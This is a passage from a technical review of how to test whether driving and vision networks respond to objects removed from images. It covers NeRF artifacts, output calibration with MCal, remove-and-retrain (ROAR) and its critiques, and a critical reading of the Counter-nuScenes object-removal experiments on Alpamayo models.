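In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024), Lindström, Hess and colleagues trained perception networks to tolerate a different kind of artifact. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can render it from new positions. This makes it useful for driving simulators, but the renderings contain blurred or distorted areas. The researchers rendered views they also had real photographs of, so they could measure the effect of the artifacts directly.

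They further trained three object detectors in two ways. The first replaced some of the photographs with NeRF renderings of the same views. The second used another network that makes any single photograph look like a NeRF rendering, which takes much less computation. The table shows average precision out of 100.

| Detector | Further training | Photographs | Renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | None | 32.2 | 13.5 |
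| FCOS3D | NeRF renderings | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| FCOS3D | NeRF-like photographs | 32.5 | 24.5 |
| PETR | None | 38.6 | 20.2 |
| PETR | NeRF renderings | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| PETR | NeRF-like photographs | 31.4 | 26.1 |
| BEVFormer | None | 38.4 | 29.1 |
| BEVFormer | NeRF renderings | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | NeRF-like photographs | 37.5 | 33.0 |

All three detectors improved on renderings. On photographs, FCOS3D lost little or nothing, but PETR lost 3.5 points with one method and 7.2 with the other, although Lindström and colleagues describe the loss on real data as little to none. Rendering artifacts are less likely to become a cue to the label here than in the go/stop models, because each rendering replaces a photograph with identical labels.

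A detector can have the same average score on photographs and renderings while making different mistakes on each. Lindström and colleagues therefore also scored each detector's output on renderings against its own output on photographs, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. This measure is more relevant to an editing test, because any disagreement is an editing effect. Training on renderings raised FCOS3D's agreement from 46.3 to 58.7 and BEVFormer's from 76.6 to 78.9, so even the trained detectors would still have a sizeable editing effect.

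Training FCOS3D on ordinary photographs with added noise, blur and colour changes, instead of on edited images, raised its agreement only slightly, to 46.5. Researchers who want a network to tolerate a particular editing tool probably need to train it on that tool's output.

Training images do not have to look real. *RAP* (2025) trained a path-planning network partly on plain drawings of traffic scenes, made from labelled boxes and lane lines, while aligning the network's internal features for drawings with those for camera images. The planner ranked first on four driving benchmarks. In principle, a researcher could test such a planner by leaving an object out of the drawing, which would leave no gap to fill. The researcher would still need to check that the planner responds the same way to drawn and photographed pedestrians.

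### Correcting the outputs without retraining

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much lighter remedy called MCal. It leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs on masked images. If z is the list of scores that a classifier gives to its possible answers, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. For four possible answers, that is only 20 numbers. To find them, the researcher runs the network on many images and on masked versions of the same images. The training then adjusts W and b so that the corrected answer on each masked image matches the network's original answer on the intact one. This problem is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local optima, so standard training methods reach the best possible values of W and b for the given images.

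Suppose a classifier gives log-odds of +1.5 for a tumour on an intact scan and −0.5 once irrelevant parts are blacked out. If masking lowers the log-odds by about 2 on most scans, adding 2 brings the score back to +1.5. Because the shift tends to grow with the masked area, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masked fraction.

They tested MCal on medical images, medical text and tables of patient data. They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the classifier gave each answer on masked inputs and on intact ones. MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image collection. It often reduced bias more than retraining the whole network on masked inputs did, though retraining gave the lowest bias on brain scans, 0.0007. The corrected classifier was at least as accurate as the original, and the attribution methods LIME and SHAP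 ranked the important regions in brain scans better when applied to it.

The measure of bias is lenient because opposite errors cancel out, as they can in Zhu and colleagues' check of generated street scenes. The correction is also limited because it uses only the network's outputs. If two edited images produce the same scores, they get the same correction, even if a smear misled the network in one and had no effect in the other.

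Before using MCal in a driving test, a researcher would need to fit it on placebo edits only. MCal trains the corrected output to match the network's output on the intact image, even when the mask covers the tumour. If it were fitted to images with pedestrians removed, it would learn to restore the plan the network made when the pedestrians were visible, which would erase the object effect.

Invented figures illustrate the correction. On two unedited road images, a network plans 8.0 and 4.0 m/s. After a placebo edit that inpaints an empty patch in each image, it plans 6.8 and 3.4 m/s, so the edit lowers the planned speed by 15%. In another scene, the network plans 3.0 m/s with a pedestrian in view and 5.95 m/s after an edit removes them. Dividing 5.95 by 0.85 gives a corrected speed of 7.0 m/s, which raises the pedestrian's estimated effect from 2.95 to 4.0 m/s. Like subtracting a control,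 this works only if the placebo edits affect the network as the real edits do. Sridhar and colleagues tested black patches on images, not inpainting, and did not test any planners.

### Which network does the test describe?

An output correction fitted this way has one clear advantage over retraining, because the network under test is still the one in the car. Retraining produces a second network with different weights, which may use different evidence. The same objection applies to remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which trains a new network to judge explanations of an old one.

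The objection doesn't apply if the deployed network was trained on edited images from the start. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, for example, the go/stop model trained on masked clips is also the one used to identify the cause of a stop. A company could train its planner this way, but it would have to use the same editing tool in training and testing, and accept any drop in performance on unedited photographs, like the one seen with PETR. Outside researchers usually can't do this because they receive a network that has already been trained.

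A network retrained on edited images can perform like the original on ordinary images but respond differently when an object is removed. In Shetty and colleagues' tests, the original and retrained networks had the same road overlap, 0.86, on photographs with cars. Removing a car disturbed the road labels in 21% of images for the original network and 9% for the retrained one. Testing only the retrained copy would have underestimated how much the original depended on cars.

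## What did the remove-and-retrain debate establish?

Researchers working on image classifiers had already debated whether to retrain a network before judging it on damaged images. They wanted to check whether attribution methods give the highest scores to the pixels the network relies on. The usual check deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the method found the right pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that accuracy could also fall because images with deleted pixels look unlike the training data.

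A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New copies of the network, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the damaged images, and the first network failed mainly because they looked unlike the images it was trained on.

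### The ROAR procedure

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to take the strangeness out of the test. It has five steps.

1. Train a network on the original images, and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
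3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Repeat the training five times for each condition and average the results.
5. Compare the accuracy with that from a random ranking of the pixels.

Removing the pixels that a good attribution method ranks highest, then retraining, should lower accuracy faster than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), using 540 altered training and test sets.

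Three basic methods did worse than random on all three datasets: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one; and Guided Backprop, a modified gradient. None clearly beat a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's results over 15 noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the results before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

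Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show why retraining seemed necessary. Only four of its 16 inputs were informative, and they deliberately ranked the useless ones first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

### When two inputs carry the same information

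Suppose a network predicts whether the car ahead is braking. The car's two brake lights always agree, and the network has learned to use only the left one. A perfect attribution method ranks the left light first. To apply ROAR, a researcher deletes the left light from every image and trains a new network, which learns to use the right light instead. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the left light counts as unimportant under ROAR, although the original network used nothing else.

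ROAR can also prefer a wrong attribution method to a correct one. Suppose the original network uses a cue that is right 70% of the time and does not use another that is right 95% of the time. A correct method ranks the weaker cue first. When that cue is deleted, the retrained network may learn to use the stronger one, raising accuracy to 95%. A wrong method ranks the stronger cue first, and deleting it leaves accuracy at 70%. ROAR favors the method that yields lower accuracy after retraining, so in this case it would rate the wrong method higher.

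In both cases, ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, not what information the original network used. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) describe this as a gap between the model's knowledge and the information in the data.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. They argued that if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy holds, the inputs may have been uninformative or may have had duplicates. To detect duplicates, they suggested testing several deletion levels and looking for a sharp drop when the last copy disappears. This would reveal that the brake lights are redundant, but it wouldn't credit the attribution method for finding the left one. A perfect map of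 the original network gives the right light a score of zero, so the test may not delete that light until late, along with the sky and the kerb.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried to solve the problem for language models. Their example is a film review that contains both "great" and "really liked it". A model retrained without "great" can still classify the review as positive. Recursive ROAR, their version of the test, recomputes the importance scores from the new model after each round of deletion, so "liked" should rank highest next. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset, it removed the inputs in an ideal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse. But each round ranks the inputs of a different model. In the brake-light case, the second round would correctly show that the second network uses the right brake light,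 which the first network never used.

Cai and colleagues found another reason for some of the poor ROAR results. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the chosen answer, and ROAR deletes these pixels last. In a handwritten 9, for example, the pixels with negative scores can form a 4. ROAR leaves this 4 in images of a 9 but deletes the same strokes from images of a real 4, where their scores are positive. A new network trained on the edited images can therefore learn to classify a leftover 4 as a 9.

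The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Accuracy should be low when the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest are removed first and high when they are kept.

| Dataset | Random ranking (%) | Integrated Gradients, top pixels removed (%) | Integrated Gradients, top pixels kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
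| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

The method fails the first test and passes the second. The sign of the scores probably explains only part of this. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic methods' scores, which removes the sign, the methods rose only slightly above random and stayed far behind SmoothGrad-Squared. The success in the last column may also be partly an illusion, because the positions of the remaining pixels can themselves identify the class.

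### How the shape of the deletion reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The network retrained on the painted images can then use the position of the paint, so accuracy doesn't fall at all.

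They separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask of deleted pixels and x′ the image after filling. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits that A reveals about B, and a vertical bar means "given". Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class from the filled image, and it largely determines the accuracy ROAR reports. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the filled image does not reveal.

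In the left-or-right example, if both sides are equally likely and the background is always the same, the class carries exactly one bit of information.

| | Visible fill | Undetectable fill |
|---|---|---|
| I(C; x′ given M), remaining pixels | 0 | 0 |
| I(C; M), mask | 1 | 1 |
| I(C; M given x′), not revealed by the image | 0 | 1 |
| I(x′; C), total | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 50% |

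The deletion removes the object completely in both columns, and only the quality of the fill differs.

The leak is large in real data. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 masks alone, and it reached almost 80% accuracy with some masks, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. They also trained a small network to find the filled pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill was flat.

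**Noisy linear imputation** replaces the flat fill in order to hide the mask. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with each of the four direct neighbours weighted 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 90, the missing pixel gets 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 90/12 = 110. Where neighbours are missing too, the computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Adding a little random noise then keeps a network from recognising the exact averages.

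Rong and colleagues compared how different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods. A rank correlation of 1 means that two versions rank the methods in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

| Versions compared | Flat fill | Interpolated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the most or the least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Deleting the most or the least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
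| With or without retraining, most important pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the better, interpolated fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods. The remove-and-debias test (ROAD) therefore uses this fill on the original network, without retraining. It took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. It also tests the network that the researcher set out to explain, which matters more for driving than the time saved.

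Versions of a test can agree and still be wrong, since they may share a bias. Interpolation also works best when deleted pixels have intact neighbours. It would fill a pedestrian-sized hole with a smooth smear much like those from the oldest inpainting methods.

The choice of fill still affects results in newer work. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) deleted regions from breast scans and averaged the classifier's confidence as deletion proceeded, so a lower score means a better attribution method. With a black fill, a random ranking scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346. When they instead blocked the network's access to the deleted regions, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best method 0.336, which shows that the black fill had hidden nearly all of the best method's advantage. They tested a single classifier with only 57% accuracy, but the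 result fits the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues measured in ordinary photographs.

### Why blurring improves the score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that a better fill doesn't remove. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. Let Z stand for the network and the attribution method, X for the image and A for the attribution map. If Ã is a blurred copy of the map, made without looking at the network or the image, then

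I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Blurring a map can't add information about the network, so if the blurred map gets a better ROAR score, the score must reflect something other than how much of that information the map contains.

A map can get a better ROAR score despite containing less information about the network it describes. In a two-pixel example, each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. One network uses the first pixel. Another uses the second, and so performs at chance. A faithful map marks whichever pixel the network uses. Deleting the marked pixel and retraining gives 50% accuracy for the first network and 100% for the second, an average of 75%. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about which network it describes, yet it gives 50% accuracy for both, and lower accuracy is a better ROAR score.

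Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps in two ways, with a Gaussian filter and with a filter that gives each pixel the highest score nearby. They tried nine kinds of map on three datasets at three deletion levels, for 81 comparisons per filter. The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. The other filter improved ROAR in 74 and ROAD in 76. Many of the differences were small, and the results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse.

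The likely reason is that deleting pixels according to a blurry map removes connected regions, which destroys more of the picture's information than removing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random deletion, covering the same total area, by retraining on bird photographs.

| Area deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels (%) | Accuracy, one rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
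| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither deletion depends on a network, so the difference comes entirely from the shape. This may also help explain the results of Hooker and colleagues, who noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image.

The theorem doesn't prove that blurring makes a map worse. Smoothing a noisy measurement adds no information but can bring it closer to the truth, so some of the blurred maps may have identified the important regions better. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias, because they are unrelated to what any network uses. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' blurriness alongside their scores, but don't recommend giving up ROAR.

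Other papers still rely on ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents ROAR results on CIFAR-10 as evidence that its method finds the essential pixels most accurately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in the data.

### Shifting images instead of deleting pixels

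Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all. Each pixel stays intact until the test deletes it, so a single remaining pixel may be enough to identify the class. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One attribution method scores the pixels (1, 2, 0), matching the real difference, and another scores them (2, 1, 0). The classes become indistinguishable only when the first two pixels have both been deleted. That takes two deletions under either method, so ROAR rates the methods equally.

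ROAR also depends on the axes used to describe the image. The two images differ along a single direction in image space. Removing that difference takes two deletions if the axes are ordinary pixels, but only one if an axis lies along that direction.

GOAR instead shifts each image gradually against the direction given by its attribution map. In the example, the gap between the images is √5, or about 2.24. Shifting one image along (1, 2) can close the gap, but shifting it along (2, 1) always leaves a gap of at least 1.34, so the two methods now get different scores.

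Shifted images don't look natural, so GOAR adds a little noise and removes it with a diffusion model, which should make each image realistic again. It then trains a new network and counts how many images the network has misclassified at any shift strength tested so far. Without the diffusion step, all the attribution methods did worse than random, and the retrained network had learned grid-like patterns that the shift left behind.

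Park and colleagues tested GOAR against known answers from simple models whose reasoning is visible. On the Heloc tabular dataset, GOAR's scores correlated with six measures of correctness at 0.82 to 1.00, while ROAR's correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.80. This is good evidence for GOAR on small, well-understood models, but it's less clear how well the result transfers to photographs, where nobody knows the right answer. GOAR also still requires retraining the network. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

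### Training one network to accept deletions

A compromise is to train one network to handle inputs with parts deleted and use it to evaluate every attribution method. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early version, EVAL-X, which learns to predict the label from any subset of the input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did the same for text by fine-tuning a language model on randomly masked words. Performance did not drop on any of 16 datasets, and Recursive ROAR no longer needs retraining when it uses the fine-tuned model.

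Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches. They fine-tuned the network on images, half of which had one random patch blanked out. They then deleted each patch in turn, recorded how much the score for the correct class dropped, and checked whether the attribution method had ranked the patches in the same order. Because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the class, the mutual information between class and mask, I(C; M), is zero, and the patch's position can't leak the answer. Their proof also matters for object removal, because masks that follow the outlines of things in the image could leak information about the class.

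Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9% on intact images, and from 41.9% to 54.0% on images with the most damaging patch deleted. To check that fine-tuning had not changed the network much, Hesse and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the correct class before and after. These differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between two different architectures.

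That check is reassuring but incomplete, since Shetty and colleagues' retrained network also matched the original on ordinary photographs but differed from it on edited ones. The 12-point gain with a patch deleted could mean that the network has stopped reacting to blank squares, or that it now relies on different parts of the image. This uncertainty may not matter much for ranking attribution methods, since the rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, but it could matter a lot for measuring how strongly a network depends on something.

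*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network on larger random deletions and limits the test to deleting no more than was removed in fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning removed up to 10% of a 10,000-pixel image, and an attribution method marks 4,000 pixels as important. A test that would have deleted half of those now deletes 1,000 of them at random. Zheng and colleagues deliberately degraded existing attribution methods to create a known ranking, and their test recovered that ranking better than earlier tests did. But the limit covers only the amount deleted, and 1,000 pixels missing from a pedestrian may still look different from 1,000 missing from all over the street.

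### What carries over to driving edits

| Remove-and-retrain | Driving edit |
|---|---|
| Pixels replaced with a flat colour | The region that an inpainting tool fills |
| Random ranking | Placebo edit |
| Shape of the deleted region | Outline of the filled region |
| Duplicate inputs | Other evidence for the same object or action |

Hooker and colleagues found that deleting pixels cut accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, even though most of the useful information was still present. This is a strong argument for placebo edits, but weak evidence of how large editing effects are in driving tests, which usually fill a few percent of the image with plausible texture. The random-rectangle results suggest that a placebo should be one connected region of the same size and shape as the removed object, since scattered pixels would make too weak a control.

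How much an edit can change a network's output also depends on the output before the edit. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) deletes pixels from images of pedestrians and compares results only between detections that were equally strong before the deletion. A weak detection's confidence has less room to fall. Similarly, a planner whose planned speed is 1 m/s can slow down by at most 1 m/s, so a placebo edit in a slow scene may underestimate the editing effect in a fast one.

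In ROAR, the new network learns to associate mask shapes with labels because it trains on thousands of masked images. A driving network that has never trained on edited images hasn't learned these associations, so the leak that Rong and colleagues measured mostly doesn't apply. It does apply if the network's training included edits associated with one label, as may have happened with DROID. A fixed network might also react to a pedestrian-shaped smear because it resembles a pedestrian. To test for this, a researcher can fill a pedestrian-shaped patch and a rectangle of equal area on the same empty road and compare the network's responses. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses a related control for video, deleting the same number of randomly chosen items.

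The first objection to ROAR, redundancy, largely disappears when the network stays fixed. If a planner uses only the left brake light, erasing that light changes its plan, because without retraining it cannot learn to use the right one. The problem remains for a planner that slows down if either light is on, because erasing one light at a time does not change its plan. The same problem arises when two pedestrians block the car's path, or when the input includes both a lead car and the record of braking for it.

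Researchers can use the recursive idea here by removing one object, measuring the effect of every other object in the edited scene, and then removing another. This avoids the idea's main weakness, because every result describes the same network, which is never retrained. However, artifacts accumulate, so each round needs a placebo edit with the same number of filled regions.

Applying ROAR (remove and retrain) literally to driving would mean erasing the pedestrians from every training image and training a new planner on recordings in which drivers stop with no pedestrian in view. If the new planner still stopped in the right places, it must have predicted the stops from crosswalks, traffic lights or the car's own braking. That would be useful to know about the dataset, but it wouldn't show whether the planner already on the road responds to pedestrians.

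Driving researchers also have an advantage over those who test attribution methods, because they can compare a street scene whose pedestrian has been edited out with ordinary images of streets without pedestrians. ROAR's critics can only compare one artificial fill with another, since no real scene corresponds to a photograph with 30% of its pixels missing.

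## How well do published tests of driving networks rule out editing effects?

Panda et al. (2026) and Manalu et al. (2026) both removed objects from camera images and measured how a network's planned path changed. They tested related models from NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, but took very different precautions against editing effects.

### Building Counter-nuScenes

Panda and colleagues wanted to improve on tests that hide objects behind black shapes. One such test is a driving version of the method in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025). That method masks the objects in an image and assigns each one a share of the change in the model's answer.

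The Counter-nuScenes dataset has 3,062 pairs of images, and the two images in each pair should differ by one object. The images come from 700 nuScenes drives in Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. The detector YOLOv8 counted the visible objects in each drive, and the front-camera frame with the most objects was kept, provided that at least 1.6 seconds of recorded motion came before it. Of these frames, 210 were sampled. A segmentation network called SAM2 then traced each object's outline, and Google's Gemini image tool removed the object and filled the gap.

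Choosing the busiest frames gave 6 to 32 objects per scene, but it also made the edits harder, because the tool often has to fill the gap with part of another car or person instead of plain road. Crowded scenes also contain more objects that call for the same action, so removing one may have little effect on the network's output.

The network, Alpamayo 1, samples K possible paths for each image. Let p̄ₜ be the average position of the K paths at time step t, out of T steps. The two measures are the average deviation (AD) and the final deviation (FD):

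AD = (1/T) · Σₜ |p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)|

FD = |p̄_T(edited) − p̄_T(original)|.

Both are forms of trajectory displacement. Averaging the paths first reduces the noise, but the mean can still vary a lot when the sampled paths split between different routes. Suppose the network is equally likely to pass a van on the left or the right, and the two routes are 4 m apart. With 16 samples, the share passing on the left typically varies by about 12 percentage points by chance, which moves the mean path by 0.5 m. The description of the measures doesn't give the number of samples, K, so it is hard to say how large this noise was.

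### Which objects moved the path

| Object | Removals | Mean AD (m) | Middle half of AD values (m) | Mean FD (m) | Scenes where it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 | 9 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 | 0 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 | 48 |
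| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 | 1 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 | 78 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 | 0.759 | 0 |

A further 66 objects belong to rare classes, which account for the remaining three first places.

Most removals had little effect, but a few had a very large one. The biggest shift, 7.8 m, came from removing a car. Panda and colleagues point out that traffic lights scored higher than cars and people, in line with their importance on the road. However, traffic lights scored only 0.024 m higher than people, and fire hydrants scored higher than all three.

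### Does realistic inpainting rule out artifacts?

Panda and colleagues argue that a realistic fill keeps the edited image close to the network's training data, and conclude that one can interpret changes in the output "as responses to the removed object rather than to rendering artifacts". This is a reason to expect a smaller editing effect than with black shapes, but it does not rule one out. The paper contains no control edit, no human check of the edited images and no measurement of changes outside the masks.

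Such checks are feasible with this type of editor. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* also used a Google image model, and it had two people check every edited image, measured changes outside the masks, and remade all the edits with a second tool. Panda and colleagues have an alternative pipeline based on LaMa and FLUX Fill but report no results from it.

Some of the missing controls would have required little extra work. The original images went through the network under three seeds, so the distance between the mean paths from any two of those runs estimates the noise floor without running the network again. One placebo edit per scene would have added 210 images to the existing 3,062.

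Panda and colleagues also examined how the network processes the fill by comparing its visual features at the object's position before and after each edit, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. The result was about −10⁻⁷, which they interpret as a sign that the inpainted region is more consistent than the original. But cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the true value cannot be negative. A value of that size is typical of rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, which suggests that the compared features were identical. Removing a bus should change the features where the bus had been, so the comparison may have used the wrong features. Either way, the result is not evidence that the fill looks natural to the network.

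Another of their internal results makes artifacts more of a concern. In about 17% of cases, the signal passed to the part of Alpamayo 1 that generates the path barely changed, yet the path changed substantially, with an AD of up to 1.18 m. Faint editing traces might therefore also cause large changes in the path.

The rest of the input was also unusual. The network received one still image from one camera, and the other three cameras were black, whereas Alpamayo models normally receive several frames from four cameras. Since this applied to both images in each pair, it can't by itself explain why the network responded to them differently. But a network with three black cameras may react more or less strongly to a change in the fourth than it would with a full view.

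### Unstable rankings and a tennis racket

Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three network seeds and reported that the results were unstable. Of the objects that ranked in a scene's top three by AD, 39.7% stayed there across seeds, and 14.6% kept their exact rank. An object's highest and lowest ranks were 4.7 places apart on average.

These figures are still better than chance, so the rankings contain some information along with a lot of noise. If the rankings were random, with an average of 14.6 objects per scene, a top-three object would stay in the top three in one repeat run about 21% of the time and across all three runs about 4% of the time. The average gap between an object's highest and lowest rank would be at least 7 places.

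Panda and colleagues take the instability as a sign that the network rarely relies on a single object. That could be true, since redundant objects would each have small effects that noise could easily reorder. But noise would also reorder the rankings if most of the objects had no effect.

Running the network with several seeds doesn't test for artifacts, because every run used the same edited images. An artifact that slows the network under one seed will probably slow it under the others, so even a perfectly stable ranking could partly reflect artifacts. To test for this, the researchers would have had to repeat the edits as well.

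In one scene, the object with the most influence was a tennis racket, which is weak evidence that something went wrong. Hydrants, umbrellas, benches, handbags and similar objects make up about 3% of Counter-nuScenes, so random rankings would put one of them first in about six of the 210 scenes. The racket was the only one that came first. The label came from an automatic detector, so the object may not have been a racket. The result could reflect an artifact, sampling noise or a real response to whatever was there, and a few more fills of the same region would help to tell these apart.

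The more ordinary first places are also less informative than they seem, because random rankings would have given similar shares. People make up 20% of the objects and 23% of the first places, and traffic lights make up 17% and 20%. Trucks and buses are the clear exceptions, with 6% and 1.5% of the objects but 14% and 4% of the first places, and they also tend to have the largest masks.

A comparison with the human driver's recorded path gives another reason for caution. For each removal, Panda and colleagues measured how close the best sampled path came to the recorded one. If a driver braked for an object and the network did so for the same reason, removing the object should usually move the plan away from the recorded path. But 49.3% of removals moved the best path closer to it. Panda and colleagues suggest that the network uses the scene as a whole, but small random shifts would also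 bring the path closer about half the time.

### Why mask area cannot settle the question

AD rose with mask area, with a correlation of 0.25. The top-ranked objects averaged 38,706 pixels, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second and under 5,000 for those ranked below fifth.

Artifacts would be expected to produce this pattern, because a larger mask needs more invented pixels and hides more of the background, but so would a correct response to the objects. An object's area in the image is proportional to S/Z², where S is its real frontal area and Z its distance. A car 10 m away covers four times as many pixels as the same car 20 m away, and it matters more, because at 8 m/s the network's car would reach it in 1.25 seconds instead of 2.5.

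The correlation of 0.25 doesn't show that the editing effect is small either. Mask area accounts for about 6% of the variation in AD in a straight-line fit, but the editing effect could be larger, because a small smear in the lane ahead may affect AD more than a large one on a building.

Comparing objects with equal masks at different distances would be more informative. The back of a bus has roughly three times the area of the back of a car, so a bus 34 m away covers about as many pixels as a car 20 m away. If nearer objects had more influence than distant ones with the same mask area, the number of invented pixels couldn't explain the difference. NuScenes includes distance measurements, so researchers could make this comparison with the existing edits. A placebo patch the same size as each object would test the editing effect more directly.

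### The evidence from traffic lights

Traffic lights provide the best evidence for a real object effect in Counter-nuScenes. Because they are small, removing them requires few invented pixels, yet it moved the path more on average than removing cars did.

The colour of the lights also mattered. Panda and colleagues could identify the colour of 119 of the 531 lights. Removing a red light moved the path by an average of 0.758 m, compared with 0.229 m for a green one. Red and green lights are the same size and usually hang in front of similar backgrounds, so the fills should be about equally good. This makes the comparison a natural control, although the paper doesn't present it as one.

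The control is imperfect because the cars were in different situations. A network waiting at a red light may be close to switching between staying and going, so any disturbance, including an artifact, could have a large effect. The direction of the change would help separate the two explanations, since removing a red light should make the path longer, while a smear that resembles an obstacle should make it shorter. AD is a length, so it doesn't show direction, but the researchers could get that from the paths they already have.

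### Removing the objects that a model names

Whereas Panda and colleagues removed every object they could detect, Manalu and colleagues removed only objects that a model had named as a reason for its action. They tested Alpamayo-1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo-R1, and a different model, AutoVLA, on 349 recorded driving events. Alpamayo-R1 appears to be the same network as Alpamayo 1, since Panda and colleagues cite the Alpamayo-R1 paper when they refer to Alpamayo 1.

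A detector located the named object in the first frame where it was visible. Segmentation networks then outlined the object and tracked it through the later frames. The researchers repeated this for every camera that showed the object and corrected the outlines by hand. This takes much more work than editing one still image.

The choice of removal tool was based on ratings from five annotators, who scored 100 edited results on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample covered different cameras and object sizes. Annotators judged overall realism before they saw the original frame, then answered the other questions with the original and edited frames side by side.

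| What annotators rated | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Removal of the object and quality of the fill | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Removal of shadows, reflections and glare | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
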